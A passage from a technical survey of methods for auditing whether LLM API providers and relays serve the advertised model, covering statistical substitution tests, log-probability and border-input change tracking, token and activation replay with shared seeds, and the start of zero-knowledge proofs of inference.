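For an honest relay, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. With four turns, F exceeds 15.5 in 5% of cases. Suppose the four values of u are 0.10, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.30. None is below 0.05, but F is 16.4, so the auditor rejects the claim that the relay served the genuine model throughout.

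Tian tested this on 160 conversations with Sonnet or Sol that had no substitution and 240 in which one of three substitutes for each model took over. After four audited turns, the test detected 81% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the conversations without one. It detected 78% of the switches from Sonnet to Haiku and 97% of those from Sol to Luna. The lowest rate was 57%, for switches from Sol to MiniMax. The 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

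A simpler test with a fixed threshold did nearly as well, detecting 77% of the substitutes in the same conversations. But its threshold came from honest conversations recorded at the same time and with the same settings. An auditor will rarely have these, and LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need them. A variant that compares the replies' embeddings, similarly to Model Equality Testing, detected every substitute at a false-positive rate of 0.05, so the choice of reference seems to matter more than the choice of statistic.

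A relay can also choose a model at random for each later turn. In tests with open-weight models and eight official replies per turn, LINEUP detected 78% of such relays after eight turns when they replaced half the turns, but only 35% when they replaced a quarter.

The auditor has to collect the official replies at about the same time as the relay's and with the same settings, including the reasoning effort. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test wrongly rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. A change at the developer during those days could explain this, although the run also used a different reasoning setting. The evidence for coding agents is also limited, because the only pilot with tool definitions never executed any tools. LINEUP treats the official API as genuine, so it can detect substitution by a relay but not by the developer.

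### When the provider recognises the audit

All of these methods assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. But a provider can send any probe it recognises to the genuine model, as it can with benchmark questions. In Tian's tests, a simple text classifier recognised 98% of probe questions about identity, random choices, model knowledge and opinions, and mistook only 1% of ordinary requests for probes.

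A provider that recognises an auditor's probes can use a substitute model for every ordinary request while the auditor sees very little substitution. If it recognises 98% of probes and answers those with the advertised model, only 2% of the auditor's answers come from the substitute. An audit of 20 probes then has a 67% chance of receiving no answers from the substitute. Sending more probes may not help, because repetition makes an audit easier to notice.

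Disguising the probes helps to some extent. When Tian embedded them in natural requests, the classifier recognised 46% of them, down from 98%. KBF's factual questions were the hardest to recognise. The classifier missed all of them when it had seen nothing similar, and recognised 40% after one example.

The better remedy is to audit with prompts that look like ordinary use. If the provider can't tell which requests belong to the audit, it has to substitute them at the same rate as everyone else's, so the audit measures what customers receive. *API-TAIL* and the rank test by Zhu and colleagues both send each prompt only once and can use real users' questions. LINEUP goes further by auditing the customer's own conversation and sending its extra requests only to the official API. The classifier flagged none of 320 turns from such conversations as probes.

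An answer to an everyday question usually provides less evidence than an answer to a well-chosen random string, so an auditor using ordinary prompts needs more answers or the model's weights. The prompts also have to be private. Both *API-TAIL* and Zhu and colleagues took many of theirs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that a provider could also download and look for among incoming requests.

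A provider may also use signals other than the text of requests to recognise an audit. Wu, Zhao and colleagues assume that a relay's behaviour can vary by account, and a new account that sends 200 unrelated questions in ten minutes looks unusual however natural each question is. Customers can avoid this problem more easily than outside auditors because they can test saved answers to their normal requests, which leaves no separate audit traffic for the provider to recognise.

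## Tracking an endpoint over time with log probabilities and sensitive prompts

A customer whose software already works with an endpoint may only need to know whether the model has changed since last week, not which model it is. An auditor can check this by comparing the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This works for closed models too, because it needs neither the weights nor a trusted copy. The baseline also reflects the provider's usual temperature, system prompt and hardware, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which settings are legitimate and is less likely to mistake honest variation for a substitution.

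Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to such changes in 2023 with a study of ChatGPT. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got better at some tasks and worse at others between two releases several months apart. But these were openly different versions, so the study didn't show that a model had changed silently under a fixed name. Detecting silent changes requires repeated testing, which can be expensive. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

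### Comparing log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper test. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly from request to request because of numerical noise, so the auditor repeats the request and averages the values for each token. The size of the shift between two periods is:

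S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)| over tokens i = 1 to n

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor uses the lowest value on that list, since the missing token can't have been more likely than that.

Suppose an API returns only two tokens, and the auditor makes four requests each week:

| | "The" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Last week | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −1.20, −1.17, −1.22, −1.19 |
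| This week | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.59 | −1.05, −1.08, −1.04, −1.07 |

The average for "The" fell from −0.505 to −0.595, and the average for "It" rose from −1.195 to −1.060. So:

S = (0.090 + 0.135)/2 = 0.1125

A permutation test checks whether noise could explain this. There are 35 ways to split the eight replies into two groups of four, and no other split gives an S above 0.075. The p-value is therefore 1/35, or about 3%.

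This change would have been hard to detect from the text alone, because "The" remained the most likely token and its probability fell only from about 60% to 55%. By the sample-size formula for benchmark scores, an auditor who could only count how often answers began with "The" would need about 1,200 answers from each week to detect the drop.

### How strong the signal is

Researchers disagree about how useful log probabilities are. In April 2025, Cai and colleagues rated them the strongest evidence available without special hardware, but the abstract of their September 2025 revision concludes that inference nondeterminism defeats methods based on log probabilities.

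*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published that December, supports a more favourable view. It tested detection on 290 copies of five small open-weight models, altered by fine-tuning, removing some weights, or adding random noise to the weights. To imitate a busy server, the researchers mixed their requests with other traffic. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5.

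| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First-token log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clearer than the difference in accuracy, because the confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap. But log probabilities were much better for detecting very small changes. They reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while about 6% had to be removed before the algebra questions reliably detected the change, and about half for Model Equality Testing. Log probabilities could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

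The researchers then sent an hourly request to each of 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those suspected changes affected open-weight models. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

This monitoring was far less sensitive than the laboratory test because the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule probably missed most small changes. The rule had to be strict because even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint in a year of hourly tests.

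These results don't necessarily contradict the revised conclusion of Cai and colleagues. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a local copy has to allow for differences in hardware and software, which can hide a small change to the model. When the auditor instead compares the endpoint with its own earlier outputs, the hardware and software are usually the same in both periods. Noise therefore seems to be a serious obstacle to proving which model is running, but a manageable one when detecting a change.

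### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to start the response.

If only two tokens are plausible, and the model's raw score for the first is higher by Δ, the probability of the first token at temperature T is:

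p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T))

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and an update raises Δ, the first token's logit minus the second's, from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability p rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough. But if Δ was already 2, the model would pick the first token practically every time at that low temperature, both before and after the update. Low temperatures therefore help detect small updates only on prompts whose top tokens are nearly tied.

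Exact ties should almost never occur, but low-precision arithmetic can round two different scores to the same value. Numerical noise can also change which of two nearly tied scores is higher from one request to the next. The auditor can find prompts that produce these ties or near-ties by sending random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer.

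B3IT collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. At each later check, it collects three more answers per prompt and calculates the total variation distance between the old and new shares of each answer:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| over all answers a

If the reference answers were split evenly between A and B, and the three new answers are all A, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. An unchanged endpoint would give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence. All five prompts would each give three identical answers in only about one in 1,000 checks. With hourly checks, that is still eight or nine false alarms a year, so a persistent change is much better evidence than a single unusual result.

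On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. These tests used the same kinds of alteration as the log-probability study. Neither benchmark included quantized copies, so neither directly measured how well its method detects quantization, one of the most commonly suspected substitutions.

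The researchers found border inputs at 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints, although some of these needed extra reasoning tokens for each query. They had to search separately for each model, because near-ties in one model were almost unrelated to near-ties in another. The method failed on two endpoints where the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. It also can't be used as designed on current Claude models, which reject temperatures below 1.

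In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company recorded that it would now route requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI disclosed this change, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

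### Methods for longer answers and for known weights

An auditor with neither log probabilities nor control of the temperature can still compare ordinary text. Dima and colleagues asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as word count, vocabulary and sentiment. For each feature, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

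D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all values x

If 40% of last month's answers had at most 100 words and only 25% of this month's do, D is at least 0.15.

In tests, texts from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, were combined into mixtures of 11,000. Word count alone distinguished 97% of pairs of mixtures in which the successor's share differed by 3 percentage points. It worked this well because the successor's texts were more than twice as long on average, an unusually clear difference. A quantized copy would probably write answers of similar length, so word count would be far less useful for detecting it.

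The same approach detected a change in the system prompt that was hard to notice in individual answers. Dima and colleagues added a line telling Llama 3 70B to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". Across 3,000 book reviews, the average sentiment score fell from 0.584 to 0.420.

If the original weights are available, an auditor can instead construct sensitive prompts mathematically. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, designed such a method for developers who upload a model to somebody else's cloud. It searches for a prompt x that maximises:

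J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

H(x) is the entropy of the first output token, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and ∇H(x) measures how quickly that entropy changes as the weights change. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Unlike B3IT, RESF looks for prompts whose first token is fairly predictable under the original weights but becomes less predictable after a small change to them.

The auditor then sends the prompt up to 100 times. RESF raises an alarm if a token outside the original list of likely tokens appears too early, or if the proportions of the different answers don't fit the original model at any temperature. The second check tests a limited version of the composite null, which allows for an unknown temperature but not every other legitimate setting.

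Results for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters were:

| Change | Detected with one prompt | Detected with five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 38% to 82% | 97% to over 99% |
| 4-bit copy | 62% to 86% | over 99% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 32% to 64% | 98% to over 99% |

False-positive rates were 0.2% to 1.5% with one prompt and at most 0.5% with five. The single-prompt figures are a safer guide because the five-prompt results seem surprisingly good. For an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, going from one prompt to five raised detection from 38% to 97% and lowered the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 0.4%. If the five prompts were independent and an alarm from any one of them counted, detection would be about 91% and the false-positive rate would rise to about 4%.

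Hu and colleagues also ran all their experiments with the same software and type of GPU, so the false-positive rate at a real provider could be higher. Generating 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two GPUs. The prompts look like gibberish and are easy for a provider to recognise, although surrounding them with ordinary text makes them much harder to spot.

### When to raise an alarm

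*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection. The auditor calculates a statistic W after each check and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. A higher b reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes.

One well-known version, CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would be unconvincing on their own:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t − c)

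*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* suggests CUSUM as a possible improvement. Each day, CUSUM adds Z_t − c to a running total W, resets W to zero if it turns negative, and signals a change when W exceeds a threshold b. Z_t is the latest measurement, scaled to average zero while the endpoint is stable, and c is an allowance for noise. If c is 0.5, b is 4, and an update raises the average measurement to 1.5, W grows by about 1 a day and crosses the threshold around the fifth day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also combines evidence from successive checks, and publishes its monitoring results on a website.

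Changes that affect only some requests remain difficult to detect. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, so a test that sent three requests then would have had a 59% chance of seeing none affected.

A provider could also recognise a monitoring prompt such as "x" and keep returning old results for it. Longer prompts worked about as well for log-probability tracking, so an auditor can use ordinary-looking ones at a somewhat higher cost.

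### Version names and response metadata

Many providers offer dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to indicate that the name will keep referring to one release. A general name such as gpt-4o can move to a newer release. The log-probability study found no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, which is consistent with the dated name still referring to the same release.

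A dated name gives less assurance that a model is unchanged when a company other than its developer hosts it. The same study detected three changes at Fireworks' endpoint for DeepSeek V3-0324, whose date is part of the developer's name for the weights. In January 2026, Together began sending requests for that model to DeepSeek V3.1. A fixed release name doesn't usually commit a provider to particular hardware or inference software. It also doesn't rule out changes to the system prompt, which caused three incidents with the Grok chatbot on X in 2025.

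Some APIs also return a system fingerprint with each answer. A new fingerprint is a useful reason to run further tests, but an unchanged one is only as reliable as the company that returns it. A reseller's software writes the response that the customer receives, so it could make one genuine request, save the metadata and attach it to thousands of answers from a substitute model. Ordinary web encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the data only while it travels to and from the reseller.

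### What stability and change can prove

A long record of stability is no evidence of the provider's honesty if a substitute was already in place at the first measurement. RESF can avoid this problem because its reference comes from the original weights. With the other methods, the auditor should test the model's identity when monitoring begins.

A detected change doesn't prove dishonesty either. The cause could be a safety update, a repaired bug or a new type of GPU. When the log-probability researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 45 suspected changes in the two live studies, a public record directly confirms only the Mistral replacement at Together.

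After an alarm, the auditor can check the provider's changelog and repeat an identity test that is insensitive to small differences, such as KBF's factual questions. If the endpoint fails that test after passing it earlier, a different model is a plausible explanation. If it still passes, the cause is more likely a change in settings, hardware or precision, and the customer can ask the provider which it was.

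## Recomputing a provider's output with a shared seed or activation record

A verifier who has the claimed model's weights can check an answer token by token instead of comparing whole texts, which usually diverge after the first differing token. In a replay, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's earlier tokens. A different token counts as one mismatch, and the comparison continues. If each token matches 98% of the time, a 200-token answer has 196 matches on average, even though all 200 would match only about 2% of the time.

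Replay also takes less computing time than generation, because a model has to run once for every token it writes but can process existing text in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that replay often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as generation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 3 to 10 times.

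### Sharing the random numbers

A plain replay shows how likely each token was. In Token-DiFR (Karvonen et al.), the provider and the verifier also share a sampling seed, so the verifier can predict the exact token the provider should have returned.

Many servers, including those that run vLLM, choose tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. For each token i in the vocabulary, the server draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, g_i. It then adds the noise to the model's raw score for that token, the logit ℓ_i, and takes the highest total:

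g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

chosen token = the i with the highest ℓ_i + T × g_i

T is the temperature. Each token is exactly as likely to be chosen as under ordinary sampling, but the seed fixes all the noise in advance. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they can choose different tokens only if their logits or settings differ.

Let t* be the provider's token and t̂ the token that the verifier would have chosen. The post-Gumbel logit difference is the gap between their totals, using the verifier's logits:

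δ = [ℓ(t̂) + T × g(t̂)] − [ℓ(t*) + T × g(t*)]

Suppose the provider returned "The sky cleared" at temperature 1, and the replay gave these totals:

| Provider's token | Logit + noise | Verifier's choice | Logit + noise | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 5.0 + 0.3 = 5.3 | The | 5.0 + 0.3 = 5.3 | 0 |
| sky | 4.00 + 0.50 = 4.50 | sea | 3.20 + 1.32 = 4.52 | 0.02 |
| cleared | 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5 | darkened | 3.9 + 0.8 = 4.7 | 2.2 |

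The provider and verifier agree on the first token. They nearly agree on the second, where a rounding error on the provider's GPU could easily explain why "sky" scored higher than "sea". They clearly disagree on the third, because the provider's logits would have to differ from the verifier's by 2.2 to produce "cleared".

A single large gap doesn't prove substitution. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly, about one token in 10,000 had a gap of nearly 2 or more, so they average δ over many tokens and cap extreme values. The average was below 0.005 for the honest set-ups, 0.04 for a 4-bit copy and 0.51 for the right model with the wrong seed.

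Ollama and Hugging Face's software use a different sampling method. They lay the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw one random number and choose the token whose segment contains it. Small errors in many earlier segments can add up and move the boundaries of a likely token's segment. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) found that honest servers disagreed with the verifier about 2.5 times as often with this method as with Gumbel-max.

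### How much the tokens reveal

Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three models, using honest and altered set-ups, and replayed them on an H200 GPU with 16-bit weights. They report that over 98% of tokens typically match exactly. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the rate was about 99% in every honest set-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B varied more:

| Provider's set-up for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that matched |
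|---|---|
| Same GPU type and engine as the verifier | 99.9% |
| A100 GPU | 97% |
| Hugging Face engine | 95% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is far more likely than the rest. An honest provider using A100s matched no more often than one that had switched to 8-bit weights. The match rate alone is therefore a poor test for this model unless the verifier knows the provider's hardware. The average gap doesn't help either, because it was larger for the honest A100 provider (about 0.02) than for 8-bit weights (about 0.01). Only 4-bit weights had a larger average gap than the A100 provider, at about 0.05.

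With 300 tokens from the same model, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate below 1% should use more tokens. Across thresholds that strict, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. Token-DiFR needed several thousand tokens to detect when the model's cache, its saved results for earlier tokens, was stored in 8-bit form.

Karvonen and colleagues also report that a few thousand tokens are enough to detect 8-bit weights, which the rank test by Zhu and colleagues could not do reliably. The A100 results for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that the verifier would also need to know the provider's hardware. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test substitution with a different model, but that should produce clear disagreements more often than a quantized copy of the right model.

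Small temperature changes are much harder to detect. When the honest set-ups included both A100 and H200 GPUs, 10,000 tokens gave an AUC of only 0.77 for detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With a false-positive rate below 1%, the test did no better than chance. Multiplying the same noise by 1.1 rarely changes which token is chosen, so the wrong temperature produced fewer mismatches than an honest change of GPU. When the verifier used the same GPU type and engine as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

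Without a shared seed, the verifier can still calculate the average surprisal of the provider's tokens under the claimed model. This test detected the change in temperature better than Token-DiFR did, but it needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect quantization. It is also easy to evade. Lowering the temperature of a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.89 made its average surprisal match the original's, and detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because a lower temperature can't make it choose the same tokens as the original.

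### Spot checks on ordinary APIs

A customer who requests answers at temperature zero can use a version of Token-DiFR without arranging a seed. The noise then drops out of the formula, and δ is the verifier's highest logit minus its logit for the provider's token.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each host 2,000 prompts, replayed about 500,000 tokens per host, and compared the scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit model and the same model with an 8-bit cache, close to what Groq advertised. SiliconFlow, which advertised 8-bit weights, scored close to the 8-bit copy.

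Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit model. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older version of Llama's prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The researchers did not separate the prompt's effect from other causes, and they don't treat a high score as evidence of a worse model. An auditor could test for this effect by replaying the answers with the older prompt format. If the score then fell to the level of the 16-bit copy, the prompt format would explain nearly all of the difference.

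These checks are good at finding accidental mistakes, but a dishonest host can recognise them. It could run the claimed model whenever a customer sets the temperature to zero and a cheaper one for all other requests. To audit ordinary requests, the verifier needs the seed or some other record from the provider.

### Records of the model's internal values

A provider can return a compressed record of its calculation along with the text. The record usually comes from the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. A modern model's final layer has at least 4,096 of them per token, so sending them all would take a lot of bandwidth.

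TOPLOC keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. It encodes these pairs as a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points, so the provider can send the curve's coefficients instead of the pairs themselves. The verifier runs the text through the model and checks whether its own activations are close enough to the recorded ones. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too loose to detect quantization, but a verifier can detect it from the same records with a threshold fitted to the model.

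Their own method, Activation-DiFR, mixes all D activations into a much smaller number, k. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random k × D matrix P. If a is the provider's list of activations and â the verifier's, the distance between the two records is:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

These random projections approximately preserve distances, so a large difference between a and â usually survives compression. Activations also provide evidence at every token, whereas Token-DiFR provides no direct information about the provider's logits when both sides choose the same token. Activation-DiFR therefore needs far less text. It detected a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and an 8-bit cache from about 16 tokens.

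Activation-DiFR also needs smaller records than TOPLOC. In the hardest comparison, with the provider on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. When the provider and verifier both used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed less than half a byte per token.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) uses log probabilities instead of activations. The provider returns the 20 most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities, compressed to 25–31 bytes per position. The verifier picks ten positions at random, recalculates their log probabilities and keeps the tokens that appear in both lists. It then compares the two sets of log probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and accepts the provider if the p-value is at least 0.95.

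An ordinary test would give an honest provider a p-value below 0.95 about 95% of the time. LOGIC compares values for the same tokens at the same positions, so an honest provider's two sets are almost identical. Its p-value is therefore a similarity score, and the threshold of 0.95 doesn't imply any particular false-positive rate. In Singh's tests with Llama 3.2 3B, honest providers scored above 0.999 on two types of GPU, while an 8-bit copy scored about 0.150 and a 1-billion-parameter substitute about 0.006. The separation is clear, but these results cover only two substitutes for one small model.

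*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets customers check a provider without running the large model themselves. A platform with access to the claimed model's weights trains several small networks. One of these compresses the model's final-layer activations for the prompt into about 4 kilobytes, which the provider returns. The customer feeds this compressed version into another of the networks and compares the result with a label calculated from the prompt and a secret. The two should be close only if the activations came from the claimed model.

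Without the secret, a provider could calculate the correct label and then search for numbers that produce it, an attack that succeeded 99.9% of the time. Secrets have to change after a few hundred prompts, because otherwise a provider could train an adapter that makes a smaller model's activations pass.

On a single prompt, SVIP wrongly flagged honest providers 3.0% to 4.4% of the time and accepted substitutes at most 2.4% of the time. If errors on different prompts are independent, a customer could reduce both error rates below 1 in 100,000 by combining 30 prompts. But the claimed models had 13 to 70 billion parameters and the substitutes at most 7 billion, so these results are weak evidence that SVIP can detect quantized copies.

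### Why a valid record doesn't show which model wrote the text

Karvonen and colleagues object that an activation record shows only that the claimed model could have processed the text. A provider could write an answer with any model, or by hand, then run the claimed model over it once and return a genuine record. Rinberg and colleagues make the same objection to LOGIC as well as TOPLOC.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider saves nothing by writing an answer with a smaller model and processing it afterwards with the claimed model, because the provider still has to run the claimed model. This seems too strong, given their own estimate that processing existing text is 3 to 5 times faster than generating it. Suppose generating an answer with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1 unit of computing time, and computing time rises in proportion to model size. Writing the answer with an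 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.11 units, and processing it with the large model takes another 0.20 to 0.33. The total is 0.31 to 0.44 units, so the provider saves more than half the computing time, although it has to keep both models in memory. The saving would be smaller, and might disappear, if the provider wrote the answer with a quantized copy of the large model instead.

Singh presents LOGIC as resistant to a related trick, in which the provider processes the prompt with the claimed model and writes the answer with a cheaper one. LOGIC detects this if the provider returns the cheaper model's log probabilities. But the provider can avoid detection by running the claimed model over the finished answer and returning those log probabilities instead, because the test doesn't check whether the returned token was a likely choice.

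Singh also writes that TOPLOC covers only the prompt. This objection seems to concern one way of using TOPLOC, since Karvonen and colleagues describe it as a replay of the provider's output and tested it on generated tokens. The objection applies to SVIP, whose record comes from the prompt alone. An SVIP provider could process the prompt with the claimed model and generate the whole answer with another, without ever running the claimed model on that answer.

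*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the term "laundering" for writing text with a cheap model and then running the real model over it. A shared seed prevents this because it leaves the provider so little choice of tokens. Song notes that if every final token still follows the sampling rule, the provider has done nothing wrong. It has only used the cheap model to propose tokens, as many honest providers do in speculative decoding. When the stakes are high, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tokens, to check the sampling, and activations, to detect small changes in the model.

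### Replay in use

These methods have mostly been useful in networks where one party pays strangers to run a model. That party has the weights and can set the rules. INTELLECT-2, a project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of untrusted machines, used TOPLOC to decide which answers to accept. Singh tested LOGIC on Inference.net, a network of up to 10,000 GPUs that anyone with a GPU can join.

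The largest test of shared seeds so far comes from Reliquary, a network that pays independent operators to generate training answers. Between October 22 and November 2, 2026, it trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts. Fanucci and El Hassani report that 97.9% of tokens matched, even though they excluded positions where a token had a probability of 99% or more. The check adds almost no computation, because the training software has to process every answer anyway.

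Their laboratory tests show what different precisions look like on this stricter measure:

| Operator's set-up | Tokens that matched |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | about 98.6% |
| 8-bit cache | about 98.5% |
| 8-bit weights | 96.3% to 97.0% |
| 4-bit weights | about 85.5% |

Most of the operators' real match rates on mathematics problems were near 98.6%. A few were near 96.7%, which suggests 8-bit weights. But one cluster of operators with RTX 5090 cards was at about 95.5%, which nobody has explained, so a match rate can't establish which precision a particular operator used. An 8-bit cache was almost impossible to detect from a single answer, but Karvonen and colleagues could detect one, perhaps because they used the size of the gaps and combined thousands of tokens.

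Reliquary pays only for matching tokens, so an operator who uses lower precision earns less per answer, and there is no need to decide whether 8-bit weights are dishonest. This penalty isn't enough to discourage 4-bit weights, which are so much faster that an operator with an RTX 3090 would still earn 59% more. Reliquary therefore rejects any answer with a match rate below 90%. The threshold isn't higher because operators may use a slightly outdated version of the model, which also reduces the match rate. Early in the run, the threshold helped exclude an operator whose answers had match rates as low as 58%.

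### What the verifier needs

The verifier and provider must first agree on a specification that covers the prompt format, precision, temperature, sampling limits and sampling code. An honest provider running Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's engine had more mismatched tokens than a provider using 8-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left that engine out of their main set of honest results because including it made an 8-bit cache hard to detect. They suggest that providers adopt a standard sampling method, such as vLLM's, or share their own. Speculative decoding needs further rules and a record of how the server chose each token, and they have not tested their method with it.

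The provider must not choose the seed freely, because it could then search for one that makes the claimed model reproduce a cheap model's answer. If the claimed model would give a particular short answer once in 1,000 attempts, about one seed in 1,000 would produce it. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the search would usually be hopeless.

The customer can prevent this by sending the seed with the request, which vLLM already allows. Reliquary's coordinator instead derives the noise from a secret and publishes a hash of the secret in advance, so it can't change the secret later. An operator who dislikes the result can't draw new noise. But operators receive the noise for a whole answer before they start generating it, and Fanucci and El Hassani concede that an operator could therefore choose earlier tokens to suit later noise.

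Replay also requires the weights and everything in the model's context, including any hidden system prompt or reasoning. As Song notes, customers of closed models never have these. Only the developer or a third party with access to the weights can replay such a model's answers. A developer could use replay to check its own servers or a cloud company that hosts its model. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate, isolated verification server for this, mainly to detect stolen data hidden in a model's answers. This would not help a customer who suspects the developer.

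A third-party verifier could be independent of the developer, but customers would have to trust its verdict and let it read the conversations it checks. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for decentralised networks, reduces the need to trust any one verifier. Providers commit to their intermediate results, so a verifier who finds a mismatch can prove it to others. If the mismatch doesn't settle the dispute, the network requires a zero-knowledge proof.

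## Cryptographic proofs of inference

Customers of closed models can't rerun the model to check an answer, because they never get the weights. A cryptographic proof lets the provider show that particular weights produced an answer while keeping those weights secret. However, the provider has to do many times more computation than running the model takes.

### Commit, compute, prove, verify

A commitment is a short piece of data that the provider calculates from the weights and a secret random number. It is binding, meaning the provider can't later find different weights that fit it, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the weights behind a given commitment turn prompt x into output y.

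Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, built the first specialised system of this kind for language models. For LLaMA-2-13B, it works as follows:

1. **Commit.** The provider calculates an 11-megabyte commitment and publishes it. This takes 986 seconds, once per model.
2. **Compute.** The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt.
3. **Prove.** The provider generates a 188-kilobyte proof, which takes 803 seconds.
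4. **Verify.** The customer checks the proof against the prompt, the output and the commitment in about four seconds.

A reseller can copy a system fingerprint onto any answer, but a cryptographic proof of inference is valid only for one prompt and its output, so verification would fail if the reseller attached the proof to text from a substitute model.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose A holds the values entering a layer, B holds the layer's secret weights, and the provider claims that their product is C:

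A = [1 2; 3 4]

B = [5 6; 7 8]

C = [19 22; 43 50]

Semicolons separate the rows. Recalculating C takes only eight multiplications here, but about 69 billion for matrices 4,096 wide. The verifier instead picks two random numbers, u and v, and checks one equation:

C̃(u, v) = Σ Ã(u, i) × B̃(i, v) over i = 0 and 1

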